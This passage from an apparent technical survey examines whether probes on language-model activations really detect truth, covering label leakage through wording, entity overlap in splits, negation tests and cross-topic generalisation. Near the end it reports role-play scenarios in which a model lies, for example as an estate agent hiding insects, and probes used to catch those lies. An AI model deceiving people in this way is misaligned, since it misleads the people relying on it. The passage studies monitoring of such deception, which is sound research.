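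The comparison probe, which Wu and Wei call CC++, reads every layer of the model at every token. On Qwen2.5-7B, it scored at least 0.90 on seven of the 14 datasets after training on 32 labelled examples, and between 0.898 and 1.000 on all 14 with the most labels available. A probe that learns from so few examples may be relying on a clean internal representation or on an obvious word that predicts the label. The baseline's results make the second explanation a serious possibility on these datasets.

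Most of the 26 datasets concern harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training) or prompt injection (instructions hidden in data that a model reads), rather than truth. The closest to truth are one on sycophancy and one on deception. A word can also be legitimate evidence that a request is harmful, as "poison" is in a request for a poison recipe, but a word like "Peru" is not legitimate evidence that a statement is true. So the 0.70 to 1.00 range shows how easily labels leak into text, but it is not an estimate for truth datasets.

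### Minimal pairs as a remedy

In response, Wu and Wei built six datasets from minimal pairs. For the truth dataset, they took facts from Wikidata5M, a large public collection, and gave each subject one true and one false object. For example, "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is true and "Bruce Darnell served in United States Marine Corps" is false. The dataset has 1,151,844 rows across 37 relations, and the test uses 36,000 rows from the held-out relations.

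Wu and Wei dropped any fact whose subject and object shared a word, such as "The University of Oxford is in Oxford." They also used only relations in which a subject nearly always has one correct object. Otherwise, a swapped object could also be true, for example if a person had worked in two cities.

Taking false objects from the true answers of other subjects, as in the six rows about cities, fully solves the problem only if each object occurs equally often in true and false rows. In the earlier list of companies, random substitution left "United States" in 40% of the true rows but only 24% of the false ones. For 1,000 companies, the fix is to use the 400 "United States" answers as false objects for 400 of the 600 other companies, and to reassign the other countries in the same way. This is impossible when one answer is correct for more than half of the subjects. A dominant answer may be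 why Wu and Wei dropped a 38th relation, in which they could place false objects for only 758 of 1,657 subjects.

Two of the held-out relations still contain a spelling cue. A classifier that sees single statements reaches an AUROC of 0.85 on given names and 0.61 on "is a subclass of". The cue can survive a filter for shared words, which doesn't match "Genichi" with "Gen'ichi" in the Kawakami example. A probe could exploit this cue if it had learned to favour objects that resemble their subjects, as it might from training relations such as "The family name of {h} is {t}". Wu and Wei kept both relations in the test set, so a small part of the score may reflect spelling.

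The results across model sizes are better evidence that the probe uses more than text. Wu and Wei trained the CC++ probe with a million labels on seven Qwen2.5 models. Its error (1 − AUROC) fell from 0.18 on the model with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 on the one with 72 billion. In AUROC, that is a rise from 0.82 to 0.944. The errors lie close to a power law,

error = 0.15 × N^(−0.22)

where N is the number of parameters in billions, so each doubling of model size multiplies the error by about 0.86. The simpler linear probe on the last token also did better on larger models, in all five families that they tested.

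A text-only baseline would score the same for all seven models, because they all process the same statements. Telltale words therefore can't explain the improvement unless larger models also encode those words in a form that is easier for a probe to use. The number of labels needed supports the same conclusion. To cover half the distance from chance to its lowest error, the probe needed about 8,200 labels on the smallest model and 240 on the largest. This fits the idea that larger models know more of the facts and represent their truth more clearly, but it would also fit a probe that tracks how familiar a statement is, since larger models may represent familiarity better too.

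### Both answers in the prompt

Minimal pairs lose their value if the model sees both halves at once. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, report that four of the six hallucination datasets in their study place both a correct and a hallucinated answer in the prompt. They tested 22 detection methods, mostly ones that use a model's internal states, and added a text check called TXTEMB:

TXTEMB = cosine similarity of TF-IDF(hallucinated answer) and TF-IDF(reference answer)

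Despite its name, TXTEMB doesn't use text embeddings from a language model, and it isn't a trained classifier. It compares word weights only.

| Dataset | AUROC of TXTEMB |
|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.98 |
| Legal | 0.89 |
| MedHallu | 0.71 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.69 |

Hussain and Kantarcioglu flag a method's score on a dataset as an artifact if it is less than 0.05 above the TXTEMB score.

TXTEMB has drawbacks as a baseline. It needs the reference answer, which a probe reading a single statement isn't given. It also gives one number per pair of answers, so ranking single answers takes a further step. A high value is better understood as a sign that the two answers differ systematically in wording than as a score that can be fairly compared with a probe's.

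A test of their own probe, DRIFT, is more convincing. DRIFT is a logistic regression on how activations change between layers. On HaluEval, it reached 0.96 with the answers in the prompt, but it reached only 0.62 when the model generated its answers freely. The two tests differ in both the prompt and the errors to be detected, so the drop of 0.34 doesn't measure the artifact alone, but it is too large to ignore.

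Researchers use TruthfulQA more often than the other three datasets to study truth. Its questions invite popular misconceptions, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 817 correct and 817 incorrect answers. The TXTEMB score is 0.69, which is well above chance and about what a two-word difference in length gives in the worked example, though Hussain and Kantarcioglu take it as confirmation that the task requires factual knowledge.

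On Llama-3.3-70B, a linear version of Azaria and Mitchell's probe scored 0.751 on TruthfulQA, which is 0.06 above TXTEMB's 0.69 and passes the 0.05 rule. DRIFT's 0.729 doesn't pass, although the paper describes its gap as verified. Across all 12 models, the linear probe averaged 0.706 and passed the rule on only two, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B (0.874). So for most of these models, a good score on TruthfulQA is weak evidence of a truth representation.

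### Questions from after the training cutoff

Kazei argues that when a benchmark combines easy older questions with questions from after the model's training cutoff, "correct" and "before the cutoff" become nearly the same label. A probe for correct answers may then detect little more than the year. His benchmark, ConfabQA, therefore adds obscure older questions, such as who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony (Rod Steiger). The answers were probably in the training data, but a small model often gets them wrong.

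| Type of question | Number | Answered correctly by Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known, before the cutoff | 143 | 62.2% |
| Obscure, before the cutoff | 153 | 33.3% |
| After the cutoff | 488 | 19.5% |

Excluding the obscure questions, about 89 of the 184 correct answers and 54 of the 447 incorrect ones are to questions from before the cutoff. Using the formula for a single word, with p = 89/184 and q = 54/447, the date alone gives an AUROC of 0.68. For this model, the two labels are clearly related but far from identical. The date cue would be stronger for a model that answered nearly all the well-known questions correctly and nearly all the later ones incorrectly.

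Kazei's probe reads the activation at the last token of the question, before the model starts its answer. He compared it on the same folds with four baselines, which used TF-IDF, simple numerical features of the question, those features plus the subject area, and all of these plus the type of question shown in the table. On Qwen3-1.7B, the probe's accuracy was 2.4 percentage points above the strongest baseline for all questions, 3.0 points above it for questions from before the cutoff, and 2.5 points below it for obscure questions. Accuracy varied by three to six points between folds, so none of these differences is clear evidence that the probe detects anything beyond the question text.

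On Llama 3.2 3B, by contrast, probes beat the strongest text baseline by 21 to 25 points on balanced samples from two other question sets, PopQA and TriviaQA. On Qwen3-1.7B itself, a probe for a different property beat the baselines by 7.4 points. In cases where the model failed to answer correctly, this probe predicted whether it would decline to answer or give a wrong answer. So a weak result for one model and label doesn't carry over to others.

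### What a baseline may know

A text baseline trained on the same labels as the probe may learn real facts, and then it no longer measures only what a reader could guess without knowing them. A classifier that learns from a representative list of companies that "United States" is more often true than "Aruba" has learned a fact about where companies are. If the training data includes a statement that Lima is the capital of Peru and a test row states that Lima is in Peru, a classifier that can combine the two names may transfer what it learned. Text embeddings can also bring in facts from the encoder's training.

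Kazei's strongest baseline, for example, includes the question type, which is an annotator's judgement of how hard the question would be. Kazei calls this baseline a "difficulty oracle". A probe that only matched it would have recovered from the activations something that a person had to add to the text. Matching it therefore isn't a failure, but it leaves open whether the model represents more than general difficulty. However, the probe fell short on obscure questions, where the question type can't help the baseline because it is the same for all of them.

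A small gap between the probe and the baseline is therefore inconclusive if the baseline could have learned the facts from related training rows or a pretrained encoder. It is also inconclusive if the baseline is already close to the best possible score. For example, if the baseline scores 0.93 and label errors limit any classifier to 0.96, even a probe that tracked truth perfectly could gain only 0.03.

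A new test set on which the baseline does badly is more informative than a closer analysis of the gap. For given names, such a set would contain statements about people whose first names don't resemble the names they are known by. "The given name of Mark Twain is Samuel" is true, but a classifier that compares spelling would label it false. A probe that gets many such statements right must be using something other than spelling.

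## Does overlap in entities between training and test data raise the score?

Overlap in entities can raise a probe's score, leave it unchanged or push it below chance. The effect depends mostly on how the true and false labels are spread over the statements about each entity. Only a rise counts as entity leakage, but a fall can be just as misleading.

### How a familiar name gives the label away

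The simplest way overlap can raise the score is through unbalanced labels. If nine of ten training statements about Lima are true, a probe can score every statement about Lima as true just by recognising the name.

Near-copies also leak labels when they are split between training and test data. "Lima is the capital of Peru" and "The capital of Peru is Lima" state the same fact, so a probe that has memorised the label of one sentence will probably classify the other correctly. Datasets for studying hallucination contain many near-copies, because researchers often sample several answers to the same question. If a question is hard for the model, most of these answers are wrong, and a probe that detects the question can label them false from the question alone.

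Finally, a model answers questions about some entities much more accurately than others, so when the label records whether the model answered correctly, a probe can predict it from the entity. Suppose a model answers nine in ten questions about Albert Einstein correctly, but only one in ten about an obscure chemist. A probe can memorise the two names, which won't help with any other scientist. Or it can detect a general feature of the activations that marks people the model answers accurately about, which works on new scientists too. A split grouped by person reveals reliance on memorised names but not on this general feature.

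### A lookup table of entities

A hypothetical probe ignores everything in a statement except the entity's name. Its score is the share of training statements about that entity that were true.

Suppose statements about half the entities are true 90% of the time, and statements about the other half are true 10% of the time. With plenty of training rows per entity, the table predicts "true" for every statement about the first half and "false" for every statement about the second. On a row-level split, its accuracy is 90%. By the formula for a single telltale word, its AUROC is ½ + (0.9 − 0.1)/2 = 0.90, because 90% of the true statements and 10% of the false ones concern the mostly true entities. The table has no entry for entities absent from training and can only guess, so accuracy and AUROC both drop to 0.50.

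The table doesn't need many rows. With a single training row per entity, it copies that row's label, and a test row has the same label with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Here are the accuracies for other cases, with the table taking a majority vote among the training rows:

| Share true in the two halves | 1 training row per entity | 3 rows | Very many rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
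| 75% and 25% | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

So a strong imbalance leaks through even one extra row, while a mild one needs many rows per entity before it matters.

### When the lookup is always wrong

If each entity has one true row and one false row, as in the six rows about cities, the table mislabels the test row whenever the split puts one row of a pair in the training data and the other in the test data. It gives the test row the training row's label, which is the opposite of the correct one.

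In a random 80/20 split, this happens to about 80% of the test rows. For the other 20%, the partner is also in the test set and the table guesses, so expected accuracy is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. The AUROC is even lower, at 0.02, because the table ranks a true statement below a false one unless both belong to unseen entities. A score this low isn't evidence that the activations lack information about truth.

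With more rows per entity, the reversal persists but weakens. If an entity has five true and five false rows and one true row goes to the test set, four of the nine remaining rows are true. The table then gives the test row a score of 0.44, which is still on the "false" side, compared with 0 for a separated pair. A real probe, which combines the name with other features, would hardly be affected.

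A toy formula covers all of these cases. Suppose a probe scores a statement as

score = a·t + b·e

where t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and e is the label that the training rows suggest for the entity: +1, −1, or 0 if it never occurred there. The weights a and b are the strength of the real signal and of the memorised name. On new entities, e is 0 and only the real signal counts. With lopsided labels, e usually equals t, so the name adds to the signal. With a separated pair, e equals −t and the score becomes (a − b)t. The probe then ranks statements correctly if a is larger than b, and backwards if b is larger.

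### Large rises: scientists and sampled answers

Each question in ScientistQA describes a scientist, and the model chooses between two names. Several questions concern the same person. The label is whether the model chose correctly. *When the Wrong Key Wins* compares two detectors on this dataset, once with the questions grouped by person and once with them divided at random. One detector is a small neural network that reads an activation from the middle of the model. The other, the perturbation method, removes phrases from the question, records how the model's preference between the two names changes, and feeds these changes to a logistic regression.

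| Model and questions | Network, grouped | Network, random | Perturbation, grouped | Perturbation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, facts known | 0.765 | 0.904 | 0.908 | 0.917 |
| Llama, all | 0.626 | 0.808 | 0.794 | 0.819 |
| Mistral, facts known | 0.681 | 0.867 | 0.824 | 0.846 |
| Mistral, all | 0.585 | 0.788 | 0.739 | 0.789 |
| Qwen, facts known | 0.713 | 0.863 | 0.861 | 0.887 |
| Qwen, all | 0.565 | 0.783 | 0.720 | 0.768 |

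These are AUROCs. "Facts known" refers to the questions for which a separate check had confirmed that the model has the relevant knowledge.

Compared with grouping the questions so that no person occurred in both training and test data, random splitting raised the network's score by 0.14 to 0.22 and the perturbation method's by 0.01 to 0.05. For Qwen on all questions, grouping removed about three quarters of the network's lead over chance. The network beat the perturbation method on two of the six rows under random splitting but lost on all six under grouping.

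The evaluation protocol changed along with the split. According to the paper, the grouped scores come from five-fold cross-validation, while the random-split scores come from single test sets containing 20% of the questions. Combining the scores of five separately trained probes into one AUROC can lower it, because the probes' scales may differ. But the perturbation method's score changed by only 0.009 on Llama's known facts under the same two changes, so I would not expect the protocol to account for most of the network's change of 0.139.

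The paper's text also disagrees with its table. It gives the network's grouped scores on Llama as 0.730 and 0.646 instead of 0.765 and 0.626, and describes the comparison on Mistral and Qwen as incomplete, although the table includes both. On Llama the rise is between 0.14 and 0.18 whichever figures are right, but the Mistral and Qwen rows deserve less trust. A separate test supports the grouped figure for Llama. The network, trained on the known-facts questions and tested on 849 questions about athletes, musicians and buildings, had an AUROC of 0.677, which is much closer to 0.765 than to 0.904.

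In all three models, overlap helped the network more on the full set than on the known facts. This is consistent with the network memorising which scientists the model often gets wrong, since the known-facts subset leaves out most of those cases. But the full set is also larger (2,894 questions against 1,084 for Llama) and may have more questions per person, which could explain the difference instead.

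Near-copies raise the score by similar amounts. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) tests four trained detectors, once with whole questions held out and once with answers to the same question in both the training and test data. The overlap raised AUROC for every detector, by from less than 0.01 to more than 0.13.

Leakage can also inflate findings based on a probe's scores. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) estimates the difference between two groups of cases in a 4-billion-parameter model as +0.085 when different attempts at the same problem could appear in both the training and test data, and +0.037 when the researchers held out whole problems.

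### Small rises, and a model with random weights

*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) found a much smaller effect on questions about company filings, using a linear probe that predicts whether a model's numerical answer is right. One of the two datasets, TAT-QA, has 1,138 questions about 278 documents, or about four per document. Splitting by question instead of by document raised AUROC by up to 0.03.

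Wang also trained the same kind of probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights. This copy had learned nothing about companies, arithmetic or language, yet the probe reached an AUROC of 0.625. Random weights still map different texts to different vectors consistently, so the activations keep information about the words and length of the answer. If long answers are wrong more often, for example, a probe can use length to predict errors. A probe on layer 0 of the trained model, where each vector depends only on its own token, did about as well, at 0.62 to 0.67.

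Wang therefore compares the main results, which lie between 0.73 and 0.79, with a floor of about 0.63 rather than 0.5. In Garg's terms, the probes close 27% to 43% of the gap between that floor and a perfect score.

The floor is approximate because Wang measured it on 800 questions from the other dataset, FinQA, and split them into folds by question, whereas the main results keep all questions from a document in the same fold. Some of the 0.625 may therefore come from document overlap. The control also doesn't account for shortcuts that a probe can easily read only from a trained model, such as how familiar the model is with a company.

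Wang didn't try using the random copy to measure leakage separately from knowledge, but running it on both a grouped split and a row-level one would do this. The copy contains no knowledge, so any rise in its score from the grouped split to the row-level one must come from overlap or chance.

### No change, and a fall below chance

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, found that overlap had practically no effect on the score. They gave models multi-step arithmetic problems, each in a clean version and a version with a corrupted earlier answer (for example, one ten times too large), and trained linear probes to detect the corruption. Keeping both versions of a problem on the same side of the train-test split changed the AUROC by at most 0.003 in any of five model configurations, and it stayed above 0.99.

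Goel and colleagues conclude that their probes have memorised neither problems nor "template structure". The result supports the claim about problems but not about templates, because only 12 template functions generated all 500 problems. The same templates must therefore appear on both sides of a split by problem.

The probe in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* also learned from paired data, NQ-Swap, but the row-level split pushed its accuracy at layer 8 far below chance. In the toy formula, both studies have e = −t for separated pairs, but they differ in a, the strength of the real signal. At layer 8, the probe could barely detect a conflict even with the pairs kept together, so memory of the training example outweighed the real signal. Goel and colleagues' probes had a signal strong enough to separate nearly all the cases, and memory made no difference.

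The damage depends on the strength of the signal, so it probably differs between layers. With pairs kept together, the best layer in the NQ-Swap study reached about 0.88. A researcher who chose a layer by its accuracy on the row-level split could therefore pick the wrong one, and the paper advises against choosing layers this way.

### What may account for the differences

| Comparison | Rows per group | Labels within a group | Change in score when groups overlap |
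|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists, neural network (Llama, known facts) | About 3 | Can be lopsided | +0.139 |
| Scientists, perturbation (Llama, known facts) | About 3 | Can be lopsided | +0.009 |
| Sampled answers to one question | Several | Can be lopsided | Under +0.01 to over +0.13 |
| Financial documents | About 4 | Can be lopsided | Up to +0.03 |
| Corrupted arithmetic | 2 or more | Always mixed | Between −0.003 and +0.003 |
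| NQ-Swap, layer 8 (accuracy) | 2 | One of each | −0.316 |

Overlap raised scores where a group's labels could be unbalanced, and left them unchanged or lowered them where the design required every group to contain both labels. The number of rows per group explains these results less well than label balance does, because the two detectors for scientists used the same rows, but their scores rose by very different amounts.

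For those detectors, capacity is the more likely explanation. The network takes a whole activation as input, and its thousands of numbers can easily encode a person's identity. The perturbation method compresses each question to 127 numbers, 47 of which describe changes in the model's scores, and its logistic regression strongly penalises large weights. In Hewitt and Liang's control task, a neural network memorised random tags for words much better than a linear probe did, which also supports this explanation.

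An older study of words shows that capacity is not the only factor. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) probes a Czech–English translation model for parts of speech. The study splits the training sentences randomly into two halves, trains the probe on one half, and compares its accuracy on test words that occur only in that half with its accuracy on test words that occur only in the other. Chance alone therefore decides which of these words the probe has seen. Simply comparing seen with unseen words would have been unfair, because unseen words tend to be rare.

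On vectors that depend on the surrounding sentence, the neural network had a larger gap between its scores on seen and unseen words than the linear probe did (1.6 points against 0.0 with the most training data). On fixed word vectors, which are the same in every sentence, the linear probe had the larger gap at every training size. With 50 training sentences, it scored 98.5% on seen words and 74.3% on unseen ones, and more sentences shrank this gap from 24 points to 5. Perhaps the neural network depended less on memory because it could extract more of the real property from the fixed vectors.

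None of these comparisons varies one factor at a time, so the explanations remain tentative. The comparisons also don't use plain lists of true and false statements. For such a list, we can reasonably guess the effect of entity overlap from how the list was built. For example, Wu and Wei give each subject one true and one false object per relation, so a probe would gain nothing from memorizing subjects when they hold out a relation. Entity overlap would be much more likely to raise the score on a list that states only true things about some people and only false things about others.

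### Making a grouped split

*Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026), a tutorial on testing medical classifiers, recommends designing the test around what will be new when people use the system. If the classifier has to work on new patients, 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 patients count as 30 independent units. Repeating a random split of the segments a hundred times gives a stable average, but that average doesn't measure performance on new patients, because segments from the same patient can end up in both the training and test data.

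For a truth probe, the procedure could look like this:

1. Decide which names must be new. If a monitor will encounter new people but the same countries, grouping by person is enough.
2. Give each entity one identifier, so that "NYC" and "New York City" count as the same place. Wikidata lists many such aliases.
3. Link any two statements that share an entity. Statements that are connected through a chain of such links form a connected component, and each component has to stay on one side.
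4. Distribute the components over the folds so that the folds have similar sizes and similar shares of true statements. Standard software does this under names such as StratifiedGroupKFold, though large components can make an even division impossible.
5. Choose the layer and the penalty by a grouped split within the training data, and compute any averages for rescaling from the training data alone.
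6. List the entities on each side and confirm that the lists have none in common.
7. Run a row-level split with the same number of training rows and the same type of cross-validation, and report both scores. It is cheap to run a text-only baseline on both splits as well, since it can memorise names too.

Such chains can also link statements about different relations. "Marie Curie was married to Pierre Curie" and "The Louvre is in Paris" have to stay in the same split if the dataset also contains "Pierre Curie was born in Paris".

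*IRC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for recognising entities from descriptions, applies the check in step 6 and finds no entity in more than one part of its data. A search for known aliases found that 25 of 25,161 candidate texts (0.1%) revealed the name the reader was supposed to infer. When a language model checked 500 sampled texts by broader criteria, it marked 34 (6.8%) as possible leaks. Some of these may be false positives, but string matching probably misses some indirect mentions.

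Grouping also reduces the number of independent test cases, so the score's uncertainty should be based on the number of groups, not the number of rows.

### When one component swallows the dataset

The six rows about Lima, Osaka and Lyon form a single component, and longer lists of this kind usually do too. In the version with 1,000 cities and 40 countries, each city appears with its true country and one false country, which links those two countries. In a network with random links, one large component begins to form once the number of links exceeds about half the number of nodes. For 40 countries, that takes about 20 cities, and 1,000 cities are practically certain to join all the rows into one component.

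The best remedy is to split the entities before writing the false statements. A researcher could assign 32 countries and their cities to training and the other eight to the test, then draw each city's false country from the same set as the city. No rows are lost, and no city or country appears in both sets. But the test score depends on which eight countries are in the test, so the researcher should repeat the split with other choices.

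If the statements already exist, the researcher can randomly assign each entity to training or test and discard every statement that has one entity in each. With 80% of entities in training, a statement about two entities is kept with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and only 4% of all statements, or 80 out of 2,000, end up in the test set. Discarding can also break up minimal pairs, keeping "Lima is in Peru" and dropping "Lima is in Japan", which makes the labels unbalanced again. Dropping both statements of a pair is safer, but it makes the test set even smaller.

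Often the statements in a component are connected only through a few very common entities. A researcher can ignore these entities when linking statements, provided that each occurs equally often in true and false statements in both the training and test data. "Peru" can then appear in both sets, because knowing how often statements about Peru are true doesn't help a probe classify them.

Another option is to keep the split and change the comparison. *Inside-Out* measures how often a probe scores a correct answer above an incorrect answer to the same question. Memorising the subject can't help the probe, since it adds the same amount to both scores, but memorising objects still can. For example, one of the study's relations is a musician's record label, and a probe that had learned to favour a few large labels would score higher on it.

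If none of these is practical, the 2020 method for words also works for entities. The researcher picks some entities at random, removes every statement about them from the training data, and reports the test score separately for the removed entities and the rest. Statements that contain one removed and one remaining entity need their own category. The gap between the scores estimates how much the probe gains from names it saw in training.

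## Does a probe still work on new templates, negations and topics?

Even when no name appears in both the training and test sets, the sentences in the two sets are still much alike. Most lists of statements use a few templates and contain only affirmative statements, so a probe may learn a feature that matches truth only in sentences of that form. Negation is the simplest way to test for this, because adding "not" reverses the label and leaves almost every word in place.

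### Adding "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probe on a larger model, LLaMA 30b. They used the same six topics plus 10,000 statements about capital cities, again left the test topic out of training, and kept the best of ten probes for each topic and layer. They then negated some of the statements about scientific facts and companies, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and used the negated statements to test probes trained on affirmative ones.

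| Layer | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, retrained probe | Companies | Negated companies | Negated companies, retrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (last) | 0.826 | 0.408 | 0.526 | 0.722 | 0.555 | 0.567 |
| 56 | 0.821 | 0.373 | 0.568 | 0.766 | 0.460 | 0.629 |
| 52 | 0.810 | 0.373 | 0.601 | 0.742 | 0.431 | 0.596 |

These scores are accuracies. About half of the negated statements are true, so guessing would give roughly 0.5. Without retraining, five of the six scores on negated statements are below that.

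A probe that ignored "not" would give a statement and its negation the same answer, so it would be wrong about the negation whenever it was right about the original. At layer 52, where accuracy on the original statements was 0.81, such a probe would score about 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 on negated facts. The probes actually scored 0.373, so they did react to the negation, but not strongly enough to get most negated facts right.

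Levinstein and Herrmann retrained the probes on all seven affirmative lists and on the negated statements from the topic not being tested. The probes tested on negated facts, for example, saw affirmative facts during training, but their only negated examples were 550 statements about companies. Accuracy rose above chance but never passed 0.63. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the original probes had probably found some other feature that correlates with truth in the training data.

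The scores below chance support that conclusion. I find the results from the retrained probes less convincing, because the 550 negated rows made up only about 3% of their training data, which also included the affirmative version of each test statement, with the opposite label. A probe that has memorised "The earth orbits the sun" as true will tend to label the negated version true as well, just as a lookup table of names fails on separated minimal pairs. Levinstein and Herrmann treat the extra affirmative statements as helping the probes, but those statements may have lowered the score.

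Training without labels doesn't avoid the problem either. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, takes pairs consisting of a statement and its negation. The probe outputs a probability p⁺ for the affirmative statement and p⁻ for the negated one, and the method minimises

loss = (1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should if exactly one of the statements is true. The second is zero when one of them is 0, so it penalizes a probe that always answers 0.5. But a probe that gives 1 to every affirmative statement and 0 to every negated one also has a loss of zero, whether or not the statements are true. Levinstein and Herrmann got nearly this result at the last layer, where the outputs averaged 0.968 for affirmative statements and 0.035 for negated ones, and accuracy was 0.552. They had rescaled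 the activations of each group to remove the effect of the "not", but the probe still separated the two groups.

### Why the score can fall below chance

As before, t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one.

| Statement | t | p | t·p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Lima is in Peru. | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| The city of Lima is in Japan. | −1 | +1 | −1 |
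| The city of Lima is not in Peru. | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| The city of Lima is not in Japan. | +1 | −1 | −1 |

Here, the product t·p is +1 when the city and the country belong together and −1 when they don't, whether or not the sentence contains "not". Computing this match is useful for a language model, which may well do so before it works out the effect of the "not".

Suppose the activations carry both t and t·p, and a probe puts weight a on the first and b on the second:

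score = a·t + b·t·p

The score is (a + b)t on affirmative statements, where p is +1, and (a − b)t on negated ones, where p is −1. Training only on affirmative statements can't determine a and b separately, because t and t·p are equal in every row. If b is larger than a, the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones, as with separated minimal pairs.

Which weight is larger depends on how strongly the activations encode each feature. Suppose they encode truth along a direction u with strength g, and the match along a direction v, at right angles to u, with strength h. Ignoring everything else in the sentence, the activation is

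x = g·t·u + h·t·p·v

The simplest way to get a probe direction is to subtract the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones. Marks and Tegmark call this a mass-mean probe. On affirmative data it gives a direction proportional to g·u + h·v, so a is proportional to g² and b to h². Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights also favours the stronger feature, which needs less weight to produce the same score. The probe therefore inverts on negated statements when the match is encoded more strongly than truth.

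Suppose g = 1 and h = 1.5, with random noise of standard deviation 1 in every direction. The weights are 1 and 2.25. The average true and false scores then differ by 2 × 3.25 = 6.5 on affirmative statements and by 2 × (1 − 2.25) = −2.5 on negated ones. The difference between the scores of a random true statement and a random false one has a standard deviation of 2.55, which gives an AUROC of Φ(6.5/2.55) = 0.99 on affirmative statements and Φ(−2.5/2.55) = 0.16 on negated ones. The probe therefore usually scores false negated statements above true ones, even though the activations still encode truth.

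Adding negated statements to the training data fixes this. If a share q of the rows is affirmative, and half the statements of each polarity are true, the mass-mean direction becomes proportional to g·u + (2q − 1)·h·v. With equal numbers of both polarities, the second term is zero. In the numerical case, the probe stops inverting once negated rows make up more than about 28% of the data. Levinstein and Herrmann's 3% would be far too few, but their probe was a small neural network, so the calculation applies to it only loosely.

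The same two features can account for a pattern that Marks and Tegmark saw in plots of LLaMA-2-13B's activations. In early layers, the direction from false to true for statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations. In later layers the two directions were at right angles, and later still they lined up. In the toy model, the cosine of the angle between them is (g² − h²)/(g² + h²), which rises from −1 through 0 to 1 as truth becomes stronger relative to the match. Marks and Tegmark suggest something similar, that early layers represent a "close association", such as that between Beijing and China, and later layers represent something more like truth. If the match is stronger than truth in early layers, that would also explain why Poulis and colleagues found an AUROC of about 0 on negated statements there.

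### Marks and Tegmark's datasets

A probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements could still depend on the topic or the template. Marks and Tegmark wrote their datasets to test this. Each dataset has one template and one topic, and the statements are simple enough that the models could very probably label them correctly as true or false. Besides statements about cities, they used 354 statements about the meaning of Spanish words and two sets of number comparisons, such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven", with 1,980 in each set. They also added negated versions of the city and Spanish word statements, and joined statements about cities with "and" or "or".

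To limit shortcuts, they drew each false country in the city statements in proportion to how often it occurs in the true ones, so that a sentence ending in "China" is not usually true. This weakens the cue from common countries but does not remove it, as the example of the American companies showed. They made each half of an "and" sentence true with probability 1/√2 (about 0.71), so that both halves are true half the time. That balances the labels, but a probe that reads only the last half is still right 79% of the time. It is right whenever that half is false (29% of sentences) and whenever both halves are true (50%), so a score of 79% is not evidence that the activations combine the two halves.

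They trained probes on one dataset, or on a dataset and its opposite, and tested them on the others. The models were LLaMA-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. On the two larger models, probes trained on both kinds of number comparison were more than 95% accurate on the Spanish words with every probing method. The number comparisons and the Spanish words share no template, topic or vocabulary, and Garg's text-only floor rules out telltale words as the explanation. I think this is among the best evidence that the probes track truth.

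The gains from training on opposites also fit the derivation. Adding negated statements about cities helped mostly on negated statements about Spanish words. Adding "smaller than" comparisons to "larger than" ones also improved accuracy on the other datasets, which contain no comparisons. True "larger than" statements put the bigger number first, and true "smaller than" statements put it second, so training on both cancels that feature, much as training on both polarities cancels the match. On the 7B model, by contrast, the number comparisons clustered in plots by surface features, such as whether the sentence contained "eighty", and probes transferred less well.

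Marks and Tegmark also centred each dataset's activations by subtracting their average, so no cut-off had to carry over from one dataset to another. A monitor that reads one statement at a time doesn't have a balanced batch to average, so its accuracy could be lower.

### A general and a polarity-sensitive direction

*Truth is Universal* turns the two-feature account into a method. It describes the activation of a statement as

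activation ≈ topic average + t·G + t·p·P

where G is a general truth direction and P a polarity-sensitive one, and finds both by least squares. The data are six topics, most of them from Marks and Tegmark or Azaria and Mitchell, each in an affirmative and a negated version. The main results come from layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B. On topics left out of training, the AUROC along G was close to 1 for both polarities. Along P it was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones.

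The paper also shows that generalizing to new topics and generalizing to negation are separate problems. A direction trained only on affirmative statements about cities worked on affirmative scientific facts, which were new in both topic and wording, but not on negated statements. This direction could therefore score well on a held-out-topic test in the style of Azaria and Mitchell that used only affirmative statements, and the test would not reveal its main weakness.

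The paper proposes a probe called TTPD to classify statements. TTPD uses G and a direction that separates negated from affirmative statements, because the two polarities need slightly different cut-offs. The paper compares TTPD with three older methods, all trained on both polarities.

| Method | Accuracy on held-out topics | Accuracy on role-played lies |
|---|---|---|
| TTPD | 93.9% | 93.8% |
| Logistic regression | 94.6% | 79% |
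| Mass-mean | 92.2% | 90.5% |
| CCS | 84.8% | 73% |

Ordinary logistic regression did as well as the new method on held-out topics, so the balanced training data seem to matter more there than how the probe is fitted.

The last column comes from short role-plays. In one, the model plays an estate agent, and a buyer asks about insects in the house. There are 26 such scenarios, each in one version that gives the model a reason to lie and one that doesn't. One of the researchers judged 49 replies to be clear lies and 55 to be clearly truthful, and the accuracies cover only these. Since the model mostly lied when it had a reason to, a probe could do well by detecting the reason instead of the lie. The paper checks this on honest replies given despite an incentive to lie. TTPD classified 82% of them correctly, which is encouraging, but there were only six such replies.

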